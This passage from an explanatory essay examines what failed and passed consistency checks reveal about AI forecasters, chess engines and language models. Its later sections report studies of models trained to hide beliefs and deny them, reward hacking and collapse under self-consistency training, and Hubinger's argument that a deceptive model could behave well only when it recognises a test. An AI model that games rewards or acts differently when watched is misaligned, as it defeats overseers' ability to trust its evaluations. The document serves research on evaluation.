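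None of these detectors is a consistency check, so the results are only indirect evidence about the conjecture. But the trained models show how a check could expose a lie. One had learned to believe that its user was female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. On new tasks, the more capable version of these models acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time, in its answer or its reasoning. Another model did badly on mathematics questions in English but normally in other languages, so asking it the same question in two languages would reveal the difference.

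Even then, the contradiction wouldn't prove a lie. A translator who doesn't know a speaker's gender may still have to choose between masculine and feminine forms in French, and a model can be worse in one language for reasons unrelated to lying. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may also contradict its usual answers because it is staying in character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from models playing such characters, and many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.

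No published study seems to have measured whether lies account for a growing share of violations. For now, a violation is a good reason to question a model further, but weak evidence that it lied.

### Whether one wrong answer makes a model untrustworthy

A violation proves that a model isn't always right, but not that each of its other answers is unreliable. Fluri and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion from the forecasting experiment, writing that simple logical failures make any forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "inherently untrustworthy".

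An inconsistent forecaster can be more accurate than a consistent one. Suppose the evidence supports a 90% chance of an event. One forecaster gives the event 85% and its negation 20%, and another gives 50% to both. The first fails the check because its probabilities add up to 105%, but they are only 5 and 10 percentage points away from what the evidence supports. The second passes, although both of its probabilities are off by 40 points.

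The chess engine Leela fails some consistency checks but is still useful for choosing moves. At 400 nodes, its score changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in about 0.03% of positions from master-level games. If a game contains 30 such positions and the failures are independent, fewer than one game in a hundred would include a failure of this size. A human opponent makes serious mistakes far more often, so a player who wants good moves should still follow the engine.

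The comparison with Leela is a weaker defense of GPT-4, which had strong violations on 11% of negation pairs. Leela has also proved its strength by winning games, but nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2035, so a user has little evidence to weigh against the violations. The frequency of the violations and the lack of a track record are good reasons to distrust the 2023 models' forecasts, but they would not apply to every model that breaks a rule.

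Philosophers have also questioned whether inconsistency is always a fault. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers found errors in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains at least one false statement, and says so in the preface. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

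Makinson tentatively suggests that each belief can be rational even though the whole set isn't. He notes the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to make the set rational. The easiest change would be to delete the admission from the preface. The book would then pass a consistency check, but its author would be less honest about the likelihood of mistakes.

If the book has 300 statements and the author is 99% sure of each, independently of the others, the chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author should therefore be about 95% sure that the book contains an error. These probabilities are coherent, and the contradiction appears only when the author asserts each statement outright and also asserts that the book contains an error.

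How much doubt a contradiction should cause depends on the number of answers involved. If n statements can't all be true, at most n - 1 of them are true in any possible case, so their probabilities add up to at most n - 1. The average probability is therefore at most:

1 - 1/n

The limit is 50% for two contradictory statements and about 99.7% for the 300 statements and the preface. One can therefore be almost certain of the preface and of each statement in the book, even though they can't all be true.

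The paradox helps excuse a model that has to answer many questions with "yes" or "no", because such answers can't express doubt. But it doesn't excuse the World Cup forecasts, because a forecast of 50% already expresses uncertainty.

**High-stakes use.** Elsewhere in the paper, Fluri and colleagues claim more narrowly that violations show a model can't be trusted to be correct in high-stakes settings. This claim is easier to defend. A failure rate of 0.03% matters little in chess, where a player can start a new game, but in 100,000 bail decisions it would mean 30 serious errors, and nobody would know in advance which cases they were.

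Still, people contradict themselves too, so requiring perfect consistency would exclude every decision-maker and couldn't help a court or hospital choose between them. A failed check is more useful as a warning about the particular answers involved. If two answers contradict each other, they are on average no more than 50% likely to be right, however good the model's overall record, so someone should examine that case before acting on either.

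Caution is most warranted when someone can profit from a model's mistakes. Fluri and colleagues note that strong Go programs can lose to simple strategies designed against them. An opponent who knows how to cause an error can make it occur in every game, even if it almost never occurs in ordinary play.

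## What a passed check shows

A failed check proves that a model's error is at least a certain size. A passed check establishes neither a minimum nor a maximum error, so the answers may still be badly wrong.

A model that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks without knowing anything. It fails some checks on conditional probabilities, but a model that is ignorant in a different way can pass those too. Suppose a model is certain of one absurd future, in which Luxembourg wins the next World Cup and its captain then becomes pope. The model gives 100% to every event in this future and 0% to every other event. These forecasts obey all the laws of probability. For example, the conditional check requires Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B). If A is part of this future, this comes to 1 × 1 = 1 or 1 × 0 = 0, depending on B. If A isn't part of it, both sides are zero.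 A bettor can't find a Dutch book either, because if this future came about, every ticket would pay exactly what it cost.

### Errors that leave the relation intact

Suppose two questions have the same true answer t, and the model's answers are off by e₁ and e₂. A check for equal answers measures:

(t + e₁) - (t + e₂) = e₁ - e₂

Subtracting a model's answers to two wordings of the same question cancels the true answer and leaves only the difference between the errors. If the model overestimates the chance of a war by 30 percentage points in every wording, the difference is zero and it passes. On the negation check, the two answers add up to 1 + e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their errors, so a model also passes if it is 30 points too high on the event and 30 points too low on its negation. A model can also pass a check on quantities that can't fall, such as the total number of people who have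 climbed Everest, when its forecasts are wrong. If it starts from an outdated count, its forecasts may be 2,000 too low for every year but still rise over time.

A model can pass a consistency check despite an error that affects all the related answers alike, because the relation between the answers still holds. Such errors are to be expected, because a model uses much the same knowledge to answer related questions. Fluri and colleagues list missed errors among the limitations of their method and warn against absolute trust in future models that pass simple checks.

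### What a long run of passes shows

Passing many times does limit how often a model fails a check. If it fails in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent, randomly chosen cases is:

(1 - p)ⁿ ≈ e^-pn

If a system's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is about 5% when pn is 3. A tester who sees no failures in n cases can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

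In the later version of the chess experiments, swapping the players never changed Leela's score by more than 0.75 in 400,000 positions. By the rule of three, the rate of such failures is below 7.5 in a million. This limit applies only to the player swap, to differences of that size and to middle-game positions from master-level games. Smaller differences did occur. On the recommended-move check, about 40 of 400,000 positions from the same database had a difference above 0.75. The calculation also treats the positions as independent. If they came in groups of ten near-identical positions, there would be only about 40,000 independent cases, and the limit would be 75 in a million.

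The limit on the failure rate doesn't apply when someone is looking for failures. In the adversarial experiment, random search found no difference above 1 on 50,000 artificial boards, which puts the rate of such differences below 60 in a million. One of the three runs of the genetic algorithm still found one, which is possible because a rate below 60 in a million need not be zero.

Even a perfect result on a small benchmark shows little. If GPT-4 had passed all 51 sets of questions on Bayes' rule, its true failure rate could still have been almost 6%.

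A low failure rate also isn't the same as a low error rate. Suppose a check catches a share c of the model's errors and raises no false alarms. The failure rate is then c times the error rate, so the limit on the error rate is:

3 / (cn)

If the check catches half of the errors, the upper limit on the error rate is twice the limit on the failure rate, and if it catches none, there is no limit. The tester can't learn c, the share of errors the check catches, from more passes, because a model with no errors and a model whose errors all escape the check would both pass every time.

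### How much one pass should raise confidence

A user who wants to know whether a particular answer is right faces the same difficulty. Let r be the chance that the answer is right before the check, and q the share of wrong answers that pass. If right answers always pass, Bayes' rule gives:

Pr(right, given a pass) = r / (r + (1 - r)q)

For an answer that starts with a 70% chance of being right, the results are:

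| Wrong answers that pass | Chance of being right after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 10% | 96% |

A pass is good evidence only if a wrong answer would probably have failed. A second pass helps only if the second check catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose an answer passes two checks, each of which lets through 30% of wrong answers. If the checks are independent, only 9% of wrong answers pass both, and the chance that the answer is right rises to 96%. If the same wrong answers pass both checks, the chance stays at 89%, the same as after one check.

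Right answers can also fail the check if the model gets one of the related questions wrong. If a fraction *a* of right answers pass, the formula becomes ra / (ra + (1 - r)q). If right and wrong answers pass equally often, a pass gives no information about whether an answer is right.

### Wrong answers that don't change

Measuring q requires questions with an answer key. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from finance exams and on calculations from financial tables. They altered the questions in up to ten ways, such as rewording or translating them, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, and made three versions of each alteration. They scored the agreement between the answers from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as highly consistent.

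| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highly consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 |
| Less consistent | 1,577 | 801 |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, compared with 93% of the right ones. Overall, 91% of the answers were right, but this rose to 94% among the highly consistent answers and fell to 66% among the rest. High consistency was weak evidence that an answer was right, while low consistency was much stronger evidence that it was wrong. A bank that kept only the highly consistent answers would lower its error rate by about a third, but most of the errors would be among the answers it kept.

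A stricter threshold hardly helps. Answers that were wrong but consistent made up 5.24% of the total at a threshold of 0.8 and 5.05% at 1, where all the answers have to match. The study also reports that 78% of the consistent wrong answers were identical in all three altered versions. The other figures imply about 96% instead, but either way, most of these errors did not change between versions.

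Comparing the two models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Both were wrong in 282 of 4,264 shared cases, whereas chance alone would have produced only about 45. Some questions are harder than others, which makes both models more likely to miss them. A few of the shared errors could also be mistakes in the answer key, because a faulty key would mark both models wrong when both gave the right answer.

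The evidence has some weaknesses. The 23,170 cases in the table come from at most 800 questions, so they are far from independent. One of the ten alterations, negation, should have changed the correct answer, so a model that repeated its answer there was breaking a consistency rule. The share of wrong answers that were consistent ranged from 48% on the easier level of an exam for investment analysts to 83% on the calculations. A tester can't assume that a rate measured on one task holds for another, and Zhang and colleagues recommend first checking the rate on a small sample with known answers.

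### Right answers that don't survive rewording

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that some right answers were unstable. They wrote 350 families of logic problems, each with a base question and four reworded versions. In one family, the premises are that it is raining and that if it is raining, the ground is wet. The base question is whether the ground is wet, and one reworded version is whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet.

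Gu and Chen counted a family as consistent only if the model answered all five versions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the families. By this standard, even a model that is right 90% of the time, independently for each version, would be consistent on only 59% of families.

This result is compatible with the finance study, because a check can miss most wrong answers and still fail many right ones. The 60% in the finance study is the share of wrong answers that were consistent, while the logic test is mainly about right answers. GPT-5.4-mini got only about 4 base questions wrong, but 139 families were inconsistent. So in about 135 families, it answered the base question correctly and at least one reworded version incorrectly, which is 39% of its right base answers. The comparable figure in the finance study is 7%, the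 share of right answers that were less consistent.

The two studies also use "consistent" differently. A model that gave the same wrong answer to all versions of a question would count as highly consistent in the finance study but inconsistent in the logic test.

Gu and Chen's results show how a model could defeat any check for agreement. The models could answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". On 250 questions about words such as "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 chose "Cannot be determined" 5 times without extended reasoning and 119 times with it. That answer was wrong every time. If the model had given it to all 250 questions, it would never have contradicted itself, because if the truth of a statement can't be determined, neither can the truth of its negation. Gu and Chen could detect these errors because they had the right answers.

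### Systems trained to pass

A pass is weaker evidence that an answer is right if someone has prompted or trained the model to pass. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, it broke the negation rule less often but did not become reliably more consistent on other checks. A model can follow such a prompt by making its forecasts for a question and its opposite add up to 100% without improving either forecast, and a larger share of wrong answers then passes.

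Training can have a much larger effect. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without an answer key. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the training rewarded every solution that reached the most common final answer. At first this worked about as well as training with the right answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the model's accuracy on competition problems.

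On the largest collection of problems, however, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and later collapsed, just as agreement between the solutions jumped. The model had learned to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward because the solutions to each problem then all agree. By the end of training, agreement was no longer a useful sign of correctness, as it had been early on. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a smaller model trained with a similar reward mostly ended up giving the same letter as its answer to different multiple-choice questions.

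A few known answers can prevent this. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set to decide when to stop training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a related method that rewards a model for convincing an evaluator that its solutions are good. There too, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, but including the right answers for 1% of the problems kept training stable.

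Consistency training can also make bad behaviour more stable. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models that they had deliberately given faults. The training generally reduced *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. But it usually increased *sycophancy*, here meaning agreeing with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

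Africa and Mani expect consistency training to weaken faults that appear only with some wordings and to strengthen those that appear every time. Their results partly fit this. But much of the reduction in unstable faults also occurred when they retrained each model on its own answers without selecting for consistency. Even *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent, accepts that consistent behaviour "does not, by itself, guarantee transparency or honesty".

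### Tests that the tested model helped write

GPT-4 helped write the forecasting questions that Fluri and colleagues tested it on, and GPT-4o did the same for the 2024 benchmark. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that models have an advantage on tests they create. Models wrote the texts for a translation test and graded the translations, and each model ranked itself first. Part of the advantage came from the grading, which matters less for consistency checks because a fixed rule decides which models pass. The rest came from the texts, because each model wrote in a style that suited it.

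When a model generates its own consistency questions, they may be on subjects and in wording that it handles reliably. It could pass nearly all of them and still often fail questions that people write.

A failed check is informative no matter who wrote the questions. If GPT-4 gives four forecasts that break Bayes' rule, the forecasts contradict each other. Failing on questions that suit the model is, if anything, a worse sign than failing on unfamiliar ones. But a person still has to verify that the questions are related in the way the check assumes.

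### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave well only while someone is testing it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that deception is probably harder to detect from a model's behaviour than to avoid. To detect it, a tester has to outwit a capable system that is trying to hide it. A developer whose training method prevents deception may never have to do this.

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), Hubinger argues that tests that only observe a model's answers, without first training the model on the task, are reliable only if the model isn't trying to game them. Testers need some other reason to believe it isn't, because a model that games tests would game these too.

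Testers could try to disguise their tests as ordinary use, but Hubinger thinks a capable model would have the advantage, because some things are easier to verify than to produce. His example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees the factors, which it could verify with a single multiplication. Testers don't have the factors to show it, so they could never see what it would do next. A real model would presumably wait for a less extreme sign that the test was over.

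Consistency checks may catch a model that lies during a test, but not one that tells the truth whenever it suspects a test. Such a model passes because its answers are honest, but its pass is no evidence about what it will say later.

The objection is weak for a chess engine, since there is no reason to think that Leela scores positions differently when someone is testing it. It is much stronger when testers are checking whether a highly capable model is honest. A pass then means little unless they have good reason to believe the model can't recognise the test.

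In their online summary, Fluri and colleagues say they partly sympathise with Hubinger's view and would switch to examining models' internal workings if that worked better. They test behaviour because doing so "works now". They also think the two approaches can help each other, as in their white-box experiment on human-rights cases. Hubinger would keep behavioural tests and add tests of how well developers understand their models, but he concedes that nobody yet knows how to measure this reliably.

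*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* proposes using lie detectors during tests of a model's intentions. A pass would mean much more with a reliable detector, but current detectors often miss lies that a model has learned through training. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that signals from inside a model would probably not persuade people to take strong action unless they led to behaviour that people could understand. This is a good reason to look for failures, which people can see for themselves, but it doesn't make a pass more reliable.

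### Forecasts that change what they predict

A passed check can also be misleading when the forecast influences the event it predicts (*performative prediction*), as with the bank whose depositors trust the model.

Let g(p) be the true chance that the bank fails after the model publishes a forecast of p. Suppose that depositors withdraw their money if the forecast is above 30%:

g(p) = 5% if p is 30% or less, and 90% if p is higher

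A good public forecast must still be right after people react to it, so it must satisfy p = g(p). Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*, and here there are two, 5% and 90%.

If the model puts the bank's chance of failure at 40% in every wording, and its chance of survival at 60%, it passes both the paraphrase check and the negation check. That forecast might be a reasonable estimate while it stays secret, but it isn't a fixed point, because publishing it to depositors raises the chance of failure to 90%.

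A model that always forecasts 90% passes these checks, and so does one that always forecasts 5%. The checks provide no basis for choosing between them, though the choice matters a great deal to depositors.

A check can also change the outcome a model is asked to predict. Fluri and colleagues point out that people won't follow a model's recommendation if a check reveals a problem with it. If the model also forecasts whether people will follow its recommendation, the correct forecast depends partly on whether the model passes the check.

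## How checks are chosen

Fluri and colleagues argue in their online summary that a task is suited to consistency checks when its answers are hard to verify and relations between its questions could expose a wrong answer. They add that a wide range of possible answers helps, because it makes inconsistencies easier to find and measure, but isn't strictly necessary.

Consistency checks work even when answers are easy to verify, but they are worth the effort only when verification is hard. They work on contract questions with an answer key, for example, but grading against the key finds more errors.

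A consistency check is more likely to expose a model's ignorance when the possible answers cover a wider range. Suppose a model knows nothing and answers two wordings of a question independently at random. If it can only answer yes or no, its answers agree half the time. If it gives percentages spread evenly from 0 to 100, its answers are within 10 points of each other only about 19% of the time.

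The range of sensible answers has to be wide, as well as the range of possible ones. For a very rare event, every sensible forecast may be below 1%, so two forecasts can differ tenfold and still be less than one percentage point apart. Measures that use logarithms, such as the betting measure of Paleka and colleagues, are more sensitive to such differences.

### Testing what drives the decision

Fluri and colleagues advise testers to check a quantity that governs a model's decisions rather than the decisions themselves. In chess, this means comparing the model's estimated chances of winning instead of the moves it chooses.

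A tester who compares only an engine's recommended moves can miss a serious error. For example, the engine might score a position at 0.8 and its rotated copy at -0.1, but recommend the same rook move on both boards. The recommended moves can also differ without a serious error, when two moves are almost equally good.

The advice is harder to follow with language models. A chess engine's search uses its scores, but a language model's decision need not depend on a probability it writes down. The model might write that a suspect has a 20% chance of missing a hearing and then refuse bail for some other reason. Fluri and colleagues would prefer to extract such quantities from the model's internal workings when possible.

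### Whether the rule really holds

Some consistency rules follow from the definition of the task. In chess, for example, rotating a board without pawns or castling rights does not change the result, so a program can generate any number of test positions without anyone reviewing them.

The ranges of stock returns that Andrews and Sarkar used are similar. One range covers returns below -1, the next starts at exactly -1, and so on up to "at least 1", so every return falls in exactly one range. But a company may leave the stock exchange before the day in question, and then there is no return to put in any range. When they asked about a trading day several years ahead, they therefore told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed.

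Rules stated in prose are more likely to have gaps like this. For example, in the set of paraphrased questions about a conflict between the United States and China, one question asks about 100 "casualties" instead of 100 deaths. A model can reasonably give that question a higher probability than the others, but the check would still report a violation.

A tester can repair this set by requiring only that the chance of 100 casualties be at least as high as the chance of 100 deaths. This rule is sound, but it finds fewer errors than a true paraphrase would.

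The rule that the 100 metres record never rises has an exception. Ben Johnson ran 9.83 seconds in 1987 and later admitted to doping. *Council Endorses Proposal to Erase Johnson's Record* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that the sport's governing body had voted that September for a rule allowing it to erase his results. Johnson's time would count until the end of 1989, and the body's general secretary expected Carl Lewis's 9.92 to replace it in 1990. A well-informed forecaster that autumn would have predicted a record of 9.83 at the end of 1989 and 9.92 a year later. Both forecasts would have been right, but the check would have reported a violation.

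Annulments don't always raise the record. When officials struck out Tim Montgomery's 9.78 after a ruling in 2005, Asafa Powell had already run 9.77. Annulments that do raise it are rare enough that a rising forecast is still suspicious, but the check is soft. Asking for the fastest time anyone has run, including annulled times, would make it a hard check.

### What soft checks cost

Soft checks let a tester look for errors that no strict rule covers. Fluri and colleagues suggest going further by scoring how implausible a set of answers is, given what people know about the world. These methods also produce false alarms, which somebody has to separate from the real errors.

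In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 sets of answers contain an error. A hard check finds 10 of them and raises no false alarms. A soft check flags 60 of the 100, along with 10% of the 900 sound sets. Reviewers must examine 150 cases, of which 40% are real errors. The extra review may be worthwhile, since the soft check finds six times as many errors.

Now suppose a better model makes errors in only 10 sets. At the same rates, the hard check finds one error. The soft check flags 6 real errors and 99 sound sets, so only about 6% of its flags mark real errors. Fluri and colleagues expect testers to need softer checks as models improve, but using soft checks on better models also takes the most work for each real error found.

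Reviewers can vet a violation without knowing the right answer, by deciding whether some legitimate reason could explain it, as doping explains a rising record. This becomes difficult when the model knows more than they do, because they could mistake an implausible-looking insight for an error, or accept a clever excuse for a real error.

### What makes a check informative

A check is informative if wrong answers often fail it. A system that passes by design, as Leela nearly does when the players swap sides, will pass even when its answers are wrong. A tester should therefore find out how the system processes its input before counting a pass as evidence.

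A useful check also has to find errors that the tester's other checks miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and one check finds 60 of them. A second check finds 50 of those same 60, and a third finds 20 that the first missed. The third is the better addition because the second finds nothing new. Testers can't count errors without ground truth, but they can count how often sets of answers that passed all the other checks fail the new one.

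The linear program that Andrews and Sarkar use tests every consequence of the laws of probability for a given set of events, so the tester has to choose the events but not the rules. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of closely and loosely connected events. In the closely connected sets, four events divided one range of a stock's return according to what a second stock did, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the loosely connected sets, each such event belonged to a different range, so its probability only had to be no higher than that of its range. An exact sum is harder to satisfy than an upper limit, which helps explain why the closely connected sets exposed more incoherence.

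**ModelLog.** Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, give a formula for informativeness. Their framework, ModelLog, expresses rules as logical formulas about which words a language model accepts as the next word of a sentence. For example, a model that accepts "dog" after "A Golden Retriever is a" should also accept "mammal". The informativeness of a rule, in bits, is:

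I = -log₂(share of all yes-or-no combinations that obey the rule)

Two yes-or-no answers have four possible combinations. The rule "if dog, then mammal" excludes one of them, so three quarters satisfy it and its informativeness is about 0.42 bits. A rule that exactly one of two statements must be true excludes two combinations, so its informativeness is 1 bit.

Richardson and colleagues also correct a model's score for chance, using the same formula that Mancoridis and Hitzig used for models checking their own work. A model that obeys a rule with 80% probability scores 0.2 on "if dog, then mammal", but 0.6 on a rule with 1 bit.

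The next table shows how often the smallest and largest of four Gemma 3 models obeyed each rule with a higher probability than chance.

| Rule | Combinations that obey it | Informativeness | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a retriever is a dog and dogs are mammals, a retriever is a mammal | 7 of 8 | 0.19 | 81% | 40% |
| If a retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 3 of 4 | 0.42 | 80% | 45% |
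| A statement or its negation, not both | 2 of 4 | 1 | 19% | 19% |
| Mammal or reptile, not both | 2 of 4 | 1 | 49% | 55% |
| Paris is in France or in Germany, not both | 2 of 4 | 1 | 19% | 24% |

The formula treats each answer as a coin flip, so it measures how hard a rule is to satisfy by chance. It doesn't predict how often a particular model will break the rule. The last three rules have the same informativeness, but the larger model satisfied one of them more than twice as often as either of the others. That model also broke the least informative rule more often than the one about mammals and reptiles.

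The larger model's poor results on the first two rules again raise the question of soundness. Those rules are true of dogs, but the test measures which words a model expects next, and people usually write that a retriever is a dog, not that it is a mammal. Richardson and colleagues adjust the probabilities for the number of plausible next words, but this may not remove the effect of common usage. They warn against concluding that larger models reason worse.

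They also point out that the most informative rule isn't always the most useful for diagnosis. A rule about n yes-or-no answers can provide at most n bits of information, and only if it allows just one combination of answers, which makes it an answer key. A tester who doesn't know the answers has to use rules that allow at least two combinations. Several weaker rules can also show more precisely where a model goes wrong than a single strong rule that the model fails.

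### Thresholds and machine-written questions

The same threshold can be stricter for one check than for another, partly because chance has a larger effect on rules that involve more answers. Suppose a model obeys every rule on average, but each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The gap between two answers that should be equal then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. For a rule that adds and subtracts four answers, the standard deviation is 3 × √4, or 6 points. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the gap will exceed a 10-point threshold by chance about 2% of the time for the first rule and 10% for the second.

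Paleka and colleagues tried to account for this with their second measure, which is based on an imaginary forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. Its forecasts are slightly inconsistent by chance, and the measure expresses a model's inconsistency in standard deviations of that variation. As with the betting measure, they set the threshold at the inconsistency of forecasting 50% for an event and 60% for its negation. On the same platform questions, o1-mini's failure rate for negation was 58% by the betting measure and 61% by the second. For the "but" check, the rates were 60% and 79%. A published failure rate therefore depends on both the measure and the threshold, and a tester should choose them before seeing the results.

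Questions that models write or verify, like those in the 2024 forecasting benchmark, can also distort a failure rate. Richardson and colleagues had a model filter their examples, then examined a random 50 by hand and found them to be of high quality. Even if all 50 were sound, up to about 6% of the remaining examples could be faulty, by the rule of three.

Whether 6% matters depends on how often the model fails. Gemma 3 broke the negation rule in about 80% of cases, too many for faulty questions to explain. But if a stronger model failed only 5% of the time, faulty questions could account for every failure. It would then be better to examine the failures than a random sample. With 1,000 questions, there would be about 50 failures to read, no more work than the sample.

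### Three ways to search

Testers can sample questions at random, use a model's answers to direct the search towards failures, or use its internal workings as well.

| Search | What it needs | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A supply of typical questions | Failures are common, or the tester wants to know how common they are |
| Black-box, directed | Many cheap answers and a violation size that shows which cases are closest to failing | Failures are rare and altered questions still obey the rule |
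| White-box | Access to the model's internal workings and a way to tell which parts of the input matter | The tester can afford few tests, or wants to find a model's weakest points |

If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, random search takes 1/p tests on average to find one failure. It takes 10 tests at a failure rate of 10%, but 10,000 at 0.01%. Fluri and colleagues spent less than $2,000 on model answers for their forecasting and bail experiments, where failures were fairly common. Their chess experiments, where serious failures were rare, took the equivalent of 73.5 days on a single graphics processor.

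The genetic search for chess positions found several times as many large failures in the same number of boards. It worked because every board has a violation size, so the algorithm could select boards that were close to failing. With YES or NO bail decisions, it would have little basis for selecting suspects, since nearly all those who pass the check would look the same.

Directed search is riskier when the questions are in prose. Any random change to a pawnless board produces another pawnless board, so the symmetry rule still holds. But changing a sentence can alter its meaning, and a search that rewards large violations will favour rewordings that do. A random search might replace "deaths" with "casualties" once, but a directed search would do so repeatedly, so someone has to vet the results.

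White-box search needs the most access to a model but can greatly reduce the number of tests. In the human-rights experiment, attention weights pointed to the fact most worth paraphrasing, so the testers didn't have to try every fact in a case. *Gradients*, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, can guide a search even more precisely. They are less useful for text because one can't change a word by a tiny amount. Fluri and colleagues wrote in 2023 that gradient-based attacks on language models tended to work badly and that testers still relied on human creativity.

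Paleka and colleagues suggest another kind of directed search, in which a second model writes checks intended to make the first fail. They propose it mainly for training, where a model could learn to pass a fixed list of checks without forecasting any better. No method is guaranteed to find rare failures, and Fluri and colleagues note that it is unclear whether any search can find the important ones efficiently.

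### An example: predicting survival

Suppose a hospital wants to test a model that predicts how long patients with a certain cancer will live. Nobody can grade a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed. The forecasts can be any percentage, and several relations must hold between them. Doctors would also use the chance of survival to decide on treatment, so the tester asks for that rather than a recommended treatment.

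The questions need careful wording because medical statistics sometimes count only deaths from the disease itself. If the model counted only those deaths for one question and all deaths for another, its answers might not add up even if both were right. The tester therefore asks whether a patient will be alive on a given date, or will have died from any cause by then.

Each question goes to the model in a new session, because a model given related questions together can answer more consistently than it would when doctors ask only one. The first four questions are about one patient, whose record gives her age and cancer stage. The last three are about a fixed list of 1,000 patients.

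| Question | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Alive five years after diagnosis | 70% |
| Alive ten years after diagnosis | 74% |
| Dead within five years of diagnosis | 38% |
| Alive after five years, if she also had diabetes | 75% |
| Share of all 1,000 patients alive after five years | 76% |
| Share of the 600 patients under 65 alive after five years | 80% |
| Share of the 400 patients aged 65 or over alive after five years | 55% |

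One hard check compares the five-year and ten-year survival forecasts. Anyone alive after ten years was also alive after five, so the ten-year figure can't be higher. Here it is 4 points higher, so at least one of the two forecasts is off by 2 points or more.

**Survival and death.** The patient will be either alive or dead after five years, so the two estimates should add up to 100%. They add up to 108%, so at least one is off by 4 points or more. This check is also hard.

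Both of these violations involve the forecast of 70%, but the other two forecasts also contradict each other. Nobody can die within five years and be alive after ten, so those chances can add up to at most 100%, and here they total 112%. At least one of them is off by 6 points or more. Each of the three forecasts contradicts the other two, so at most one can be right. The linear program would find this larger conflict even if nobody had thought of the rule. A bettor who staked half a unit against each of the two events would be certain to gain 0.06 units.

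**The group and its parts.** The survival rate of all 1,000 patients must be the average of the two age groups' rates, weighted by their size:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 55% = 70%

The model's answer is 76%. If only one of the three answers is wrong, either the overall rate is 6 points too high, the rate for younger patients is 10 points too low, or the rate for older patients is 15 points too low. If the error is spread over all three, at least one is off by 3 points or more.

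This rule is strict only because the list of patients is fixed. If the tester had asked about "patients with this cancer" in general, the model's answer might have reflected a different mix of ages. The tester could then require only that the overall rate lie between the rates of the two groups, as the answer of 76% does.

**An added illness.** Diabetes should usually lower a patient's chance of survival, but adding it to the record raises the model's forecast from 70% to 75%. This check is soft, so a doctor has to look for an explanation. Patients with diabetes might see doctors more often. Earlier detection of their cancers wouldn't explain the rise, because the record already gives the cancer's stage, but frequent appointments might also lead to quicker treatment of later complications. If so, 75% could be correct for patients who receive this extra care, despite the violation. It would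 still be dangerous to conclude that diabetes protects people and to cancel the appointments, so the hospital has to understand why the forecast rose before using the model.

The tester would next repeat each question to see how much the answers vary by chance. The tester would then use patients drawn at random from the hospital's records to measure how often the model contradicts itself in ordinary use. A directed search could then vary the age, stage and test results to find the worst cases. The hard rules hold for any patient, so they would still be valid for the patients this search produces.

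### The checks compared

The table lists the main checks for chess engines, forecasters, legal models, graders and the survival model. Checks are labelled "Hard" on the assumption that the questions are worded correctly.

| Case and check | Relation between true answers | Hard or soft | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: rotated board without pawns | Same score | Hard | Scores that depend on the board's orientation | The same misjudgment in every orientation |
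| Chess: players swapped | Same score | Hard | Different treatment of White and Black | Any error that affects both colours equally |
| Chess: forced move | Opposite scores | Hard | Scores that change when the player had no choice | An error that continues after the move |
| Chess: recommended move | Nearly opposite scores | Soft for small differences | Blunders that show up one move later | Blunders that neither search discovers |
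| Forecasts: negation | Add up to 1 | Hard | Misread questions, conflicting estimates | Errors that cancel out |
| Forecasts: paraphrase | Equal | Hard if the meaning is the same | Sensitivity to wording | The same wrong forecast in every wording |
| Forecasts: one quantity over time | Never falls, or never rises | Hard for running totals, soft for official sports records | Years in the wrong order | Forecasts that are all too high or too low |
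| Forecasts: conditional probabilities | Products match | Hard | Conflicts between linked events | A coherent but false view of the future |
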